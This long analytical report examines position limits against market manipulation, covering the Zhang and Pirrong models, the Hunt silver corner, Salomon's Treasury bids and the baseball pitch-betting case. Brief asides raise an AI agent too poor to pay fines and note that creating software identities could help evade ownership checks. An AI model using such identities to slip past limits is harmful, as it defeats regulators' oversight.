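With five traders, a *κ* of 1,000 and total holdings of 3,000, the price is 20 cents too high. Halving everyone's holdings halves the error to 10 cents. Splitting the same storage capacity among ten traders instead, with no limit on contracts, reduces the error to 7.5 cents. More competition in the physical market can therefore reduce the error more than a fairly strict cap.

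The model also explains how a contract market can be much larger than the physical market it depends on. If traders also arrive at the auction with random surpluses or shortages of the good, contract positions must vary *n* − 2 times as much as these do to add the same amount of noise to the price. With 12 equal traders, that is ten times as much. The Houston ratio of 54 is not directly comparable, because it includes contracts held by people who never trade gas. Zhang suggests the rule as a rough test for regulators with little data.

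### When a limit helps everyone

Spot traders may "over-hedge", buying more contracts than they need to offset their risk, because they expect to profit from manipulating the price. But each trader's manipulation makes the settlement price less reliable for the others. Zhang compares three numerical cases to see who would gain if all spot traders held fewer contracts.

In one case, three traders profit from manipulation at the hedger's expense. They would profit more if they all held smaller positions, but none of them will cut back alone. A limit would help them and the hedger, whose contracts would follow the true value more closely. In another case, five traders have little storage capacity, and they lose more from the noise they create for one another than they take from the hedger. They would be better off if nobody manipulated, so a limit again helps everyone.

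In the remaining case, three traders have more storage capacity and little price risk of their own. When one of them overpays for the good to move the price, the others profit by selling to her. As a group, the traders would like everyone to hold more contracts and manipulate more. A position limit would help the hedger and hurt the traders.

So a limit makes everyone better off when spot traders hold more contracts than is good for them as a group. It has to be moderate, since traders with too few contracts cannot hedge their own risk. Zhang varies how strongly all traders hedge instead of modeling a fixed maximum, which would make the mathematics intractable. A regulator could influence how strongly traders hedge with a tax that rises with the square of each position.

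Traders with more storage capacity manipulate more per contract. In a fairly competitive market, a trader with 10% of the storage capacity increases her bid by roughly 10% of her contract position. Zhang therefore suggests that stricter limits may be useful for traders with more storage. US rules tend to have the opposite effect, because a company with large storage tanks or grain elevators can usually claim a larger hedging exemption. Every spot trader in Zhang's model starts out as a hedger but still manipulates. The US exemption would nevertheless help if regulators enforced its tests strictly, because a position larger than the underlying risk does not qualify.

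The natural gas exemption has a similar gap. It bars its users from holding futures that end in delivery, but not from trading gas.

Dutt and Harris based their model of limits for cash-settled contracts on research into how trades move prices. The limits in force in 2005 were largely inconsistent with the model's results. The 2020 rule still sets spot-month limits for cash-settled contracts based on deliverable supply. In Zhang's model, the number of competing spot traders also matters, but a limit of 25% of deliverable supply does not depend on that number.

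### The case against limits

ap Gwilym and Ebrahim (2013), in *Can position limits restrain ‘rogue’ trading?*, reject the idea that markets need protection from excessive speculation. In their model, a speculator who trades too much loses money, and the other traders gain it. A limit is then superfluous, because the speculator already pays for the excess. They also find that limits do harm by increasing market power and making the market less efficient, and that limits cannot restrain manipulation.

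Pirrong (2007), in *Cornered*, makes a different objection. He accepts that position limits make corners rarer and less severe, but finds that they still leave traders worse off overall. His model has one large speculator, many small ones, and hedgers who own the commodity in places other than the delivery point. The hedgers sell futures to protect themselves against falling prices, so someone has to buy the futures and accept the risk. The large speculator is the cheapest buyer because he is indifferent to risk. He can also corner the market when the contracts expire if supplies are tight.

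As an example of how the option works, suppose that the first bushel of soybeans sells for $10 at the delivery point, and the price falls by $1 for every million bushels sold. In a tight year, the first bushel costs $8 to supply, and the cost rises by $1 for every million bushels supplied. Without manipulation, a million bushels sell at $9. A speculator with contracts for four million bushels does best to demand delivery of 1.5 million, which raises the cost of supplying the last bushel to $9.50. He sells his remaining contracts at that price and the delivered soybeans at $8.50. He collects $36.5 million, which is $500,000 more than if he had sold all his contracts at $9.

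With contracts for only two million bushels, he would gain nothing from a corner that year. If the cost of the first bushel is instead equally likely to be anything from zero to $10, he corners the market 40% of the time with the larger position and 20% of the time with the smaller one. Each corner is also less profitable, so the limit reduces his average gain from corners by seven-eighths.

But someone else has to take on the two million bushels of risk that the large speculator gives up. Small speculators dislike risk and will buy only at a lower price, so hedgers either accept less for their futures or hedge less. In Pirrong's calculations, this loss outweighs the benefit of fewer corners. Corners also hurt hedgers, because the futures price jumps while the price of their own goods elsewhere stays the same. Pirrong would therefore punish corners at delivery, so that the large speculator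 could carry the hedgers' risk but would not profit from using his market power.

Pirrong's 1994 article argues for penalties after the fact. A fine increases *C* in the basic condition for manipulation instead of reducing *N*. Fines work best when an offense is easy to detect, the offender can afford to pay, the offender knows the act is wrong, and trials are cheap. Limits and other preventive measures are better when these conditions fail. He thinks corners are easy to recognize because the price at the delivery point rises above prices elsewhere and falls sharply once the contract expires. He blames courts and regulators for making the penalties ineffective and wants to eliminate position limits.

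### Which assumptions matter

Zhang and Pirrong disagree largely because their limits restrain different traders. Pirrong's large speculator takes risk from other people, and a limit reduces how much it can take. Zhang's spot traders are trying to get rid of risk, and the market maker will take all of it at no extra charge, so limiting them does not deprive anyone else of a buyer. Pirrong's objection would also weaken if his small speculators were more willing to carry risk. In his pricing formula, if the large speculator's position stays the same, doubling the other traders' risk tolerance halves the discount that hedgers have to accept.

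The two results are therefore compatible. A limit on companies that trade physical gas could improve a cash-settled gas market, while a limit on an outside speculator could damage a grain market with few other buyers. To decide which model fits, a regulator would need to know who takes the other side of hedgers' trades and at what price.

The models also differ in when manipulation takes place. In Zhang's and Pirrong's models, the trader buys contracts first and manipulates later, at settlement or delivery. The model in ap Gwilym and Ebrahim is static and has no such sequence. Their conclusion that excessive speculation enriches everyone else is therefore weak evidence about a trader who buys contracts and later distorts the settlement price.

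The case for position limits also depends on how easily a court can recognize manipulation. Zhang notes that US authorities rely mainly on proof of intent, often from emails and chat messages, and that a careful trader can avoid leaving such evidence. A corner also leaves evidence in prices and shipments, according to Pirrong, but a modest purchase of gas during the week that sets an index may look like ordinary business. Position limits avoid this problem because they apply regardless of intent. FIA reminds traders in its presentation that even accidentally exceeding a limit is an offense.

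Pirrong's condition for using fines instead of limits is that the offender can afford to pay. An AI agent with a $500 budget could not pay a large fine, so a limit would be better unless the agent's owner is liable.

Zhang's and Pirrong's models both tie the incentive to manipulate to the position a trader has at settlement or delivery, and Dutt and Harris's limits also apply to positions carried into settlement. This work supports the spot-month limits much better than the limits in other months. Pirrong observes that a limit intended only to prevent corners would apply only in the delivery month. The limits in other months serve the law's broader purpose of preventing excessive speculation from causing sudden or unwarranted price changes.

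### Evidence from actual limits

None of these models measures the effect of a real limit. Dutt and Harris used market data, but they compared existing limits with the limits their model recommended, rather than comparing markets with and without limits. Their result suggests that the existing limits were the wrong size if their model is right, but it doesn't show how much manipulation those limits prevented.

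After losing in court in 2012, the CFTC accompanied its new rule with findings that the limits were necessary and appropriate. These findings are legal judgments, not estimates of how many market corners the limits prevent. The published rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), describes the earlier system as "largely a historical remnant" from before cash-settled futures and highly liquid energy markets.

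In *Opening Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Rule*, Tarbert, then chairman of the CFTC, justified the higher limits outside the spot month on the grounds that open interest in many of the grain contracts had doubled or tripled since the last update. Raising the limits in line with open interest keeps them at a constant share of the market, but it does not establish that the original share was right. Better Markets, a campaign group, predicted in its fact sheet *The CFTC’s Forthcoming Final Position Limits Regulations Almost Certainly Will Not Limit* (2020) that the rule would fail to restrain excessive speculation.

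The CFTC estimated in 2026 that 776 respondents would each spend about 15 hours per year on the rule's paperwork, for a total of 11,748 hours. Some of those hours are hypothetical, because nobody files the aggregation reports. The estimate also excludes the cost that matters most to Pirrong, the higher price hedgers pay when a limit keeps a willing speculator out of the market.

Enforcement records show that regulators can detect large positions and punish those who hold them. In September 2024, the CFTC fined one company $1.5 million for exceeding a 2,000-contract limit. The same month, the exchange ICE Futures U.S. fined a trading firm $450,000 and made it give up $5 million in profits, partly for exceeding limits. In October 2025, the exchange operator CME fined an individual $20,000 for an intraday breach that earned no profit. Exceeding a limit is a violation regardless of intent, so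 none of these penalties is evidence that the trader tried to manipulate a price or that a price was wrong.

The 2020 rule offers only a weak test of whether federal limits reduce corners. Researchers could compare the 16 contracts that came under federal limits for the first time in January 2022 with similar contracts that remained outside the rule. But the 16 already had exchange limits or accountability levels, and FIA notes that federal limits are generally higher than the existing exchange limits, so the new limits may have restrained few additional traders. Corners are also too rare for a few years of data to reveal a moderate change in their frequency.

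## Two markets dominated by one buyer: silver in 1980, Treasury notes in 1991

Silver futures had no position limits when a Texas family began buying heavily in the summer of 1979. The investment bank Salomon Brothers gained control of nearly all of one Treasury note issue in May 1991, even though each bidder was limited to 35% of an issue. Official investigations of both cases show which holdings a limit counted and which it missed.

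### The Hunt family's silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt decided in the early 1970s that silver was too cheap at about $2 an ounce, and they accumulated about 50 million ounces. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated their later purchases and reported in *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982) that the brothers and a related company increased their silver from about 123 million ounces in July 1979 to 195 million at the end of the year.

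The company, International Metals Investment Company (IMIC), began in Bermuda in July 1979. Trusts for Bunker's and Herbert's children controlled half of its votes, and two Saudi investors held the other half. Bunker and Herbert were both officers or directors. IMIC bought 57 million ounces in six months, which was most of the increase.

About half of the 195 million ounces were in futures contracts for 5,000 ounces each. The rest was mainly metal and private contracts to buy metal. The total equaled about 15% of the world's estimated stocks. Silver had cost less than $10 an ounce before August 1979, but it reached $34.45 at the end of December and passed $50 on January 17, 1980.

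The family could buy so much because futures required only a deposit. In December, a $30,000 deposit was enough for a contract on more than $170,000 of silver. Brokers also paid out gains in cash every day, so each $1 rise in the price brought the brothers and IMIC $96.8 million. By the end of the year, the brothers had received about $1.4 billion in this way. A limit on their starting money would have restrained them very little, as with the AI agents that reinvested their sales revenue in the vending simulation.

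*Futures Trading Act of 1982* (House Agriculture Committee, 1982) describes other large buyers active at the same time, a group of mostly foreign investors who traded through the broker Conti Commodity. At its peak, the group held contracts on 38.7 million ounces. The committee could not establish whether the group was working with the Hunts. According to the SEC, one member of the group, Naji Nahas, lent the Hunts $29.5 million after the price had peaked, but a loan at that stage does not show that they had coordinated their purchases.

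### How a squeeze extracts money

Pirrong's *Squeeze Play* (2008) models who gains and loses from a corner, which traders also call a squeeze. The numbers below are invented but follow his equations.

Suppose the first ounce of silver brought to a delivery point costs $4 to supply, and the cost rises by 20 cents with every million ounces. Users there would pay $16 for the first ounce and 20 cents less with every million ounces. Without interference, 30 million ounces sell at $10 an ounce.

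One large buyer holds contracts for 100 million ounces, and smaller buyers hold contracts for another 50 million. When the contracts expire, the large buyer demands delivery of 40 million ounces. Sellers have to bring in silver until the last ounce costs $12, so they are also willing to pay $12 an ounce to get out of their other contracts. The large buyer releases them from 60 million ounces at that price. He then has to sell the 40 million delivered ounces, and users will take that much only at $8. He collects

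60 million × $12 + 40 million × $8 = $1,040 million,

which is $40 million more than he would have received by closing every contract at $10.

| Party | Gain or loss compared with a price of $10 |
|---|---|
| Large buyer | +$40 million |
| Smaller buyers of contracts | +$100 million |
| Suppliers of silver | +$70 million |
| Users of silver | +$70 million |
| Sellers of contracts | −$300 million |

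The sellers lose $300 million, but the large buyer gains only $40 million from the squeeze. Smaller buyers collect the inflated price without taking any unwanted silver. Suppliers sell more silver at a higher price, and users later buy it cheaply. The remaining $20 million is wasted because the extra 10 million ounces cost more to bring in than users will pay for them.

In this example, a squeeze is profitable only if the buyer holds contracts for more than 60 million ounces. At exactly 60 million, the buyer would take delivery of 30 million and sell contracts on the other 30 million. Demanding delivery of one more ounce would lower the price of the delivered silver as much as it raised the price of the contracts. A position limit of 60 million ounces would therefore prevent the squeeze.

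Both the sellers and the large buyer would be better off if the sellers paid him $100 million to leave the market alone. Pirrong explains that they usually cannot agree because sellers do not know how large the buyer's position is, and each small seller prefers to wait, since every contract that someone else buys back weakens the squeeze for those who remain. A large seller has more reason to settle early because it keeps more of the benefit.

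### What the metal adds

Owning the metal makes a squeeze more profitable. Suppose the large buyer also has 20 million ounces in the warehouse, the cheapest silver to deliver, and keeps them there. Sellers must then start with silver that costs $8 an ounce. With the same contracts as before, the buyer does best by demanding 35 million ounces. Sellers then pay $15 an ounce, and the delivered silver sells for $9. He collects $1,290 million, which is $290 million more than at a price of $10. His stored silver would be worth $200 million at that price, so he is $90 million ahead even if he never sells any of it.

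Owning the metal also reduces the number of contracts he needs, because demanding excess deliveries becomes profitable above 40 million ounces instead of 60 million. A position limit that counts only futures may therefore be low enough to prevent this strategy by a trader with no silver, but too high to prevent it by one who owns a large share of the stock.

Berkovitz (2010), then general counsel of the CFTC, reports in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* that the Hunt and Conti groups owned more than half of the deliverable silver in Comex-licensed warehouses at the end of December 1979. Comex was the New York exchange where most silver futures traded. The groups also held March 1980 contracts to receive silver equal to 122% of all the silver in the licensed warehouses, or at least 2.4 ounces for every ounce there that they didn't already own. Sellers would have to bring in silver from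 elsewhere, buy it from the two groups, or pay to get out of their contracts. These figures combine the two groups' holdings, although nobody had proved that the groups were connected.

The SEC calculated that the roughly 20,000 silver futures contracts held by the Hunt family and IMIC made up 9% of open interest on the two main US exchanges, but covered an amount of silver equal to 76% of the stock certified for delivery there. When the Hunts took delivery, they reduced both their futures position and the supply available to everyone else.

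### Limits that arrived late

Congress had urged the CFTC in 1974 to regulate silver futures effectively, but neither the CFTC nor the exchanges set position limits. One of the CFTC's advisory committees argued for better monitoring instead of limits, while the agency's economists wanted limits in markets that a large speculator could influence.

The Chicago Board of Trade finally adopted a limit of 600 silver contracts in October 1979. Comex followed on January 7, 1980, with limits of 500 contracts in the nearest months and 2,000 in all months combined. The Hunt group already held 24,722 contracts by September 30, 1979, according to the House Agriculture Committee.

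A trader could comply with these limits without reducing its stake in the price. In mid-January the Hunts agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces of silver from the dealer Phibro for about $1.04 billion. In return, Phibro took over 5,698 of their futures contracts, which covered almost exactly the same amount. The Hunts then held fewer futures, but they would gain or lose as much as before when the price moved.

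Phibro proposed the deal because it had sold about 12,000 contracts to protect the value of its inventory and feared that rising prices would require up to $3 billion in further payments to its brokers. Phibro resembles the large seller in Pirrong's model, who settles with the dominant buyer before the contracts expire.

On January 21, Comex restricted silver trading to hedging and to trades that closed existing positions. Chicago imposed a similar rule on the nearest contracts the next day, and the price fell about $10, to $34. On January 23, 16 days after its limit took effect, Comex told brokers to apply the limit to the combined accounts of Bunker, Herbert, their brother Lamar, Herbert's son Douglas and IMIC.

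A limit announced in advance prevents a trader from building a large position, but one imposed afterward forces the trader to sell, and a rule against opening new positions removes most of the potential buyers. People who had sold futures could still buy them back, but new speculators could not take over the Hunts' contracts. In *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert Hunt complains of "being compelled to be a seller without buyers". A $10 fall in the price per ounce reduces the value of 195 million ounces by $1.95 billion. As prices fell, the people who had sold futures began to receive daily payments, having earlier been strained by the payments they made.

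The late rule change also raised suspicions about the people who made it. Most Comex board members with large silver futures positions had sold more contracts than they had bought. The House committee found that these contracts mainly hedged metal the members already owned, so a lower price did not simply enrich them, though it could still relieve them of heavy interest costs. In 1982 the chairman of the CFTC told Congress that the agency's review had found no evidence proving a conflict of interest.

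Besides the new rules, high prices contributed to silver's fall because they had reduced industrial demand and led other owners to sell. The House committee considered the short-term effect of most of the exchanges' actions unclear. Silver mostly traded between $31 and $38.50 for the next six weeks, then fell from $29.75 on March 10 to $10.80 on March 27.

The Hunts tried to keep their position by borrowing, and their silver-related loans rose from $522 million on January 17 to more than $1.4 billion on March 27. By then they had stopped paying their brokers, which had guaranteed the family's contracts and now faced losses. Volcker (1980), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress he first heard of potentially serious financial consequences on March 26, when a brokerage called him. A group of banks later lent $1.1 billion through a family oil company to settle the debts. The late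 limits had reduced the Hunts' power over sellers, but the forced selling that followed put brokers at risk.

### The verdict and the dispute over intent

Minpeco, a state-owned Peruvian company that marketed minerals, had sold silver futures and lost heavily when the price rose. In August 1988 a federal jury in Minpeco's lawsuit found that the three Hunt brothers, IMIC and the investor Mahmoud Fustok had conspired to manipulate the market. Time's *Big Bill for a Bullion Binge* reports damages of $63 million, which antitrust law automatically tripled. After deductions for Minpeco's earlier settlements with other defendants, the judgment came to $134 million.

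In *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*, trial judge Lasker upheld the verdict in 1989. The defendants had argued that the jury should consider each one's market power separately. Lasker ruled that a court may add the defendants' shares together if a plaintiff alleges and proves that they acted jointly.

Joint action was difficult to prove for some accounts. Minpeco's analysis covered 48 accounts, and the defendants denied that conspirators controlled 17 of them. Lasker agreed that the evidence was too weak for at least some of the 17. For example, it showed only that Dale and Gordon Huddleston's trading paralleled that of the conspirators. The verdict survived because the disputed trades made up only about 12% of the silver that the defendants allegedly controlled for December delivery and 2% to 4% for February and March.

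The Hunts denied ever trying to manipulate the market. The Silver Institute, an industry body, attributes the price rise partly to inflation and to investors' strong belief that silver would become scarce. At the trial, Hendrik Houthakker, a Harvard economist who testified for Minpeco, estimated that political and economic events would have raised the price by only one or two dollars.

The two sides also disagreed about how fast new silver could reach the exchanges. Houthakker counted only metal already in the warehouses, because he understood that preparing other silver for delivery took a few weeks. Defense witnesses said it took very little time. If they were right, sellers could draw on much more silver and the Hunts had less power over them.

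In Pirrong's model, a squeezer makes money by selling contracts at the inflated price and tries to take no more metal than necessary. The Hunts kept taking delivery, and on April 2, 1980 they still owned an estimated 150 million ounces. That fits their stated belief that silver was a good long-term investment, but it would also fit a corner that collapsed before they could sell, so the model does not settle their intent. Liability required the jury to find an intent to manipulate, and Lasker held that it could reasonably do so.

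The CFTC filed its own complaint in 1985, accusing the brothers and others of manipulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunts Charged With Illegal Silver Trading* reports that the complaint also accused them of trying to get around the exchanges' restrictions. Bunker and Herbert settled in 1989, accepting fines and a ban on commodity trading.

### The 35% rule at Treasury auctions

The US Treasury borrows money by auctioning securities. The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) describes the system used at the time. Large bidders submitted sealed bids stating how much they wanted and the yield, or annual return, they would accept. The Treasury accepted the bids with the lowest yields first, and each successful bidder paid a price based on its own bid.

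If bids at the highest accepted yield exceeded the amount left, the Treasury divided that amount in proportion to the bids. A bidder could therefore get a larger share by asking for more than it wanted.

To prevent one firm from dominating the market in a new issue, the Treasury would not sell more than 35% of the issue to a single bidder. In July 1990, after Salomon had bid for more than an entire issue, the Treasury also began to disregard any part of a firm's bid at one yield that exceeded 35% of the issue. This stopped a firm from inflating its share with one enormous bid, but the Treasury still relied on the names that dealers wrote on the bids to identify the bidders.

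### Bids in other people's names

Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government bond trading, got around the rule by bidding in customers' names. On February 21, 1991, the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes, so the limit was $3.15 billion. According to a later SEC order against the firm's senior managers, Mozer submitted one bid of that size for Salomon and two more in the names of Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, without asking either customer.

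The Treasury filled 54% of each of the three bids, so Salomon received about $1.7 billion of notes from each, or 57% of the issue in total. Mozer had his staff record false sales of the notes to the two customers and back. He also stopped the usual confirmations from going out, so the customers did not learn of the trades.

The Treasury nearly discovered the false bids by accident. Mercury belonged to the same group as another bidder in the auction, S.G. Warburg, and the Treasury wrote to say it would count the two firms as one in future. Mozer received a copy and told Mercury that a clerk had made a mistake. He also told his superior about one false bid. Salomon's top managers knew of it by the end of April but did not report it until August.

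Meanwhile, Salomon dominated the May 22 auction of two-year notes. The Los Angeles Times (1991) took the following figures from the firm's report to Congress.

| Bidder named | Amount of bid |
|---|---|
| Salomon | $4.2 billion |
| Quantum Fund | $4.287 billion |
| Tiger Investments | $2 billion |
| Other Salomon customers | $130 million |

Together, these bids came to about $10.6 billion. The Quantum bid alone was 35% of the $12.25 billion issue. Salomon also financed the Quantum and Tiger purchases, which brought its direct and indirect stake to 94% of the market. Unlike the false February bids, the two large customer bids in May were for real investors. Mozer had dined with Tiger's representatives two days before the auction.

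### Squeezing a Treasury note

Dealers commonly sell a new note before they own it, planning to buy it at the auction or soon afterward. If one firm controls nearly all of the issue, the dealers have to buy or borrow the note from that firm or its customers.

A dealer borrows a note by lending cash to its owner and taking the note as security. The dealer normally earns market interest on the cash but has to accept less when the note is scarce. If the normal rate is 6% and the owner of a scarce note will pay only 4%, a dealer that needs $100 million of the notes for 30 days gives up about $167,000 in interest. The owner can borrow cheaply and later sell the notes at an inflated price.

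Pirrong cites a 1993 study by Narasimhan Jegadeesh as evidence that Salomon squeezed the two-year note. Jegadeesh found that the May notes traded at unusually high prices after the auction compared with similar Treasury securities. The immediate losses fell mainly on dealers who had sold the notes in advance. The Treasury may have received a better price in May because Salomon bid so aggressively. But dealers who fear another squeeze have reason to bid less in later auctions, which would raise the government's borrowing costs.

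### Penalties and reforms

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement*, the government sued on May 20, 1992, alleging that Salomon and others had conspired to restrain competition in Treasury securities. Salomon paid $290 million to settle with the authorities, including $100 million to compensate victims. Mozer pleaded guilty to making false statements and served four months in prison.

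Officials also began contacting some customers to check that bids were authentic, according to the Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve. They introduced written confirmations from customers who received more than $500 million of an issue. More brokers gained the right to bid for customers, so that investors would depend less on a few large dealers.

The Treasury also promised to sell more of a note if a severe shortage lasted, whatever had caused it. In the silver example, the large buyer profits because each extra ounce costs more to supply than the one before. The Treasury can create more notes at almost no cost, so it can end a shortage more easily than anyone could have ended the one in silver. This makes a squeeze much less profitable, and the Treasury doesn't need to prove who organized it.

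The agencies disagreed about whether large holders should have to report their positions. The Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted the power to require reports if other measures failed. The Federal Reserve Board thought the promise of extra notes made this unnecessary. The Treasury later adopted a reporting rule, and its *Government Securities Act Regulations (17 CFR Chapter IV)* describes changes to the rule that took effect in 2003.

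### What checking ownership would have changed

In the silver market, ownership checks would have had little direct effect before October 1979 because there was no limit to enforce, but they could have alerted lenders. The Hunts traded through about 20 brokers, and the securities firms among them did not know how much silver the family had bought elsewhere. A broker that knew the total might have demanded a larger deposit or refused some of the business.

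If the limits Comex and Chicago eventually chose had been in force from the start, one trader could have held up to 2,600 contracts across the two exchanges. The SEC lists 21 Hunt family members and related entities that traded or held silver that winter. Eight of them could have held all of the family's 20,000 contracts if the exchanges had treated each as a separate trader. If the exchanges had instead traced ownership and combined the accounts, the limit would have cut the family's futures by 87%. An ownership test like today's 10% threshold would have helped bring IMIC into the total.

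Records of who owned the warehouse silver would also have let Comex check what the Hunts told it. *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a university timeline, reports that a Comex committee interviewed Herbert Hunt on November 6, 1979. He denied working with the Conti group and said that he had no physical silver and did not intend to take delivery. By then IMIC had begun exchanging futures for metal. Ownership records would have shown how much the family and its companies held in total.

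Even complete records would not have shown whether the Hunts and the Conti group had an agreement, because separate owners can buy at the same time simply because they share an opinion. The CFTC also had trouble identifying some owners, because people who traded through foreign firms' combined accounts often failed to report their positions.

In the February 1991 auction, one call to Quantum or Mercury would have exposed the false bids. Both awards were far above the $500 million at which the Treasury later required confirmation. A dealer could try to keep each award below that amount by using more names, but would need nine to conceal a holding as large as Quantum's in May. Creating nine software identities might not be as difficult as recruiting nine large investors.

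A confirmation would not have stopped the May purchases, because Quantum and Tiger could truthfully have said the bids were theirs. To apply the 35% limit to Salomon's whole interest, the Treasury would have needed to know who was financing the notes and whether the buyers had agreed to act together. Under the later reporting rule, large holders report the notes they finance as well as those they trade, which gives the Treasury part of this information. But they report only after acquiring the notes, so the rule is better suited to detecting a squeeze than to preventing one.

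## Bets on events that one person controls: baseball pitches and speeches

The Hunts bought billions of dollars' worth of silver, but a baseball pitcher can decide some bets with one throw, and a speaker can decide others with one word. These bets are a hard test for a cap on stakes because they are so easy to manipulate. After US prosecutors charged two pitchers in November 2025, Major League Baseball (MLB) and its betting partners capped bets on pitches at $200. The CFTC, which oversees contracts on speeches, has mostly relied on other measures.

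### The Clase and Ortiz case

Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz pitched for the Cleveland Guardians. Sports betting companies let customers bet on the speed of a single pitch or on whether it would be a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), Clase began arranging pitches with a bettor in May 2023, usually promising a slow pitch or a ball, often as his first pitch to a batter. The bettor and his associates allegedly placed more than a hundred bets on these pitches and won about $58,000 on one pitch.

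The indictment describes no payments to Clase before April 2025. From then on, he allegedly asked for money several times and sometimes supplied money for bets on his own pitches. During one game that month, he spoke to the bettor by phone for about two minutes. Four minutes later, the group won about $11,000 on the speed of a pitch.

Prosecutors alleged that Ortiz joined in June 2025 and agreed to start an inning with a ball in two games. Clase was to receive the same amount as Ortiz for arranging each pitch.

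| Game | Money bet | Payout | Profit | Bribes agreed for both pitchers | Profit after bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2025 | $13,000 | $26,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| June 27, 2025 | $18,000 | $37,000 | $19,000 | $14,000 | $5,000 |

The two payouts add up to $63,000, so the indictment's figure of "at least $60,000" in winnings on Ortiz's pitches apparently includes the money that the bettors had staked. The totals for Clase's pitches (at least $400,000) and for both pitchers (at least $450,000) may also include stakes, in which case the profits were smaller.

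On December 7, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase on all four conspiracy counts: two for fraud, one for influencing games by bribery and one for money laundering. News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026) reports that the case centered on 20 pitches, 18 of them Clase's. The jury convicted Ortiz of the money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of the other three, so the claim that he agreed to fix two pitches remains an allegation. The judge had not yet set a sentencing date, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026).

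### What it costs to fix a pitch

One extra ball rarely decides a baseball game, and it looks like an ordinary pitch. Inquisitr reports that the catcher for seven of the disputed pitches testified that he saw nothing unusual about them. But the pitcher does not fully control the result. In May 2025, two bettors lost about $4,000 each because the batter swung at a pitch that Clase threw outside the strike zone.

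The main deterrent for the pitcher is the risk of getting caught. Clase had a five-year, $20 million contract, an average of $4 million a year. A $5,000 bribe would exceed his expected loss from risking one year's pay only if the chance of losing that pay was below 1 in 800. The charges also carried maximum sentences totaling 65 years, according to *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025).

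Defense lawyers asked why the pitchers would risk their careers for so little. A prosecutor told the jury that Clase had found a way to be a hero to his friends without spending his own money. If the prosecutor was right, the friends' gratitude was an outside stake that no betting limit would have covered. Clase may also have thought nobody would catch him. Either way, a league that used his salary to estimate what he stood to lose by manipulating pitches would have set the cap much too high.

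### What the $200 limit does

On November 10, 2025, the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, MLB (2025) announced that its authorized sportsbooks would cap pitch-level bets at $200 and exclude them from parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. The sportsbooks that adopted the new rules represented more than 98% of the US betting market.

Like other caps on spending, the $200 limit restricts winnings least when the outcome is unlikely. The odds on the two Ortiz pitches were roughly even, so a $200 bet could win only about $200. But a parlay can combine likely outcomes into an unlikely one with a large payout.

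Suppose a pitcher promises to throw a pitch that is both slow and a ball, and a sportsbook offers even odds on each feature and prices a parlay as if they were unrelated. A winning $200 parlay returns $800, although the pitcher controls both legs. With two such pitches, the parlay has four legs and returns $3,200. The table shows how many winning $200 bets would add up to the alleged total of $450,000, depending on whether that total means profits or payouts.

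| $200 bet | Payout | Profit | Bets needed for $450,000 in profits | Bets needed for $450,000 in payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg at even odds | $400 | $200 | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Parlay with two fixed legs | $800 | $600 | 750 | 563 |
| Parlay with four fixed legs | $3,200 | $3,000 | 150 | 141 |

Without parlays, the bettors would have needed an average of 56 to 113 winning bets on each of the 20 pitches. That would have required many more people, each of whom could have exposed the scheme.

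Adding a leg that nobody controls, such as the winner of another game, doubles the payout at fair even odds but halves the chance of winning, so the expected profit on a fixed pitch stays at $200. However, a bettor could combine the same pitch with ten different games and place $200 on each combination. If the sportsbook treated these as separate bets, the bettor could stake $2,000 on one pitch. According to WOKV, a Florida broadcaster, MLB said that banning parlays reduces both the payout and "the ability to circumvent the new limit". For the same reason, the $200 limit has to cover everything a customer bets on a pitch, not each bet separately.

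The limit makes bribery much harder to finance. Bettors would need to win 50 bets of $200 at even odds to recover the $10,000 in bribes for the June 15 pitch. A lone bettor with one account would lose $9,800. But if a pitcher tips off a friend for free, the friend can still make a $200 profit.

The rules already banned the fixing and some of the betting methods. MLB forbids players to bet on their own games or help others do so, and the sportsbooks' terms forbid customers to use inside information or bet on someone else's behalf. But one bettor allegedly had another person open a second account for him. Fifty accounts would be harder to arrange than two, but the $200 limit's effectiveness still depends on how well sportsbooks can detect extra accounts.

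### Has the limit worked?

All 20 pitches were thrown more than four months before the limit existed, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the limit. A lack of new cases would be weak evidence that the limit works, since bettors allegedly profited from Clase's pitches for two years before the scheme was discovered.

Betting records offer a better test. Sportsbooks could check whether pitches are balls more often than the odds imply when there are unusually many $200 bets that the pitch will be a ball. If this pattern was common before November 2025 and then disappeared, the limit probably helped. If it continued with bets spread across more accounts, bettors had found a way around the limit. Researchers would also need to allow for the deterrent effect of the arrests and the trial on the same players and bettors.

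The scheme came to light through betting records. TSN's *MLB, sportsbooks agree to establish limit on pitch bets amid gambling scandal* reports that someone detected unusual bets on Ortiz's pitches in two June games, and Inquisitr says the sportsbook FanDuel flagged the second one. A low limit could make such schemes harder to detect by removing the conspicuously large bets. But matching the $18,000 staked on the June 27 pitch would take 90 bets of $200, and 90 people betting the maximum on one pitch might be just as conspicuous.

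The limit takes some entertainment away from honest bettors, but the public loses almost no information because hardly anyone needs a forecast of the next pitch. A similar cap on a market about whether a company will meet a deadline could deprive managers of a useful warning.

### Contracts on words and appearances

The CFTC's Division of Market Oversight sent exchanges an advisory letter in March 2026 about contracts that are easy to manipulate. Its examples, as quoted by the trade news site InGame, include contracts on injuries, on fights between players, and on outcomes that depend on one person or a few people, such as a game's referees. A contract on a single pitch would fit the last category.

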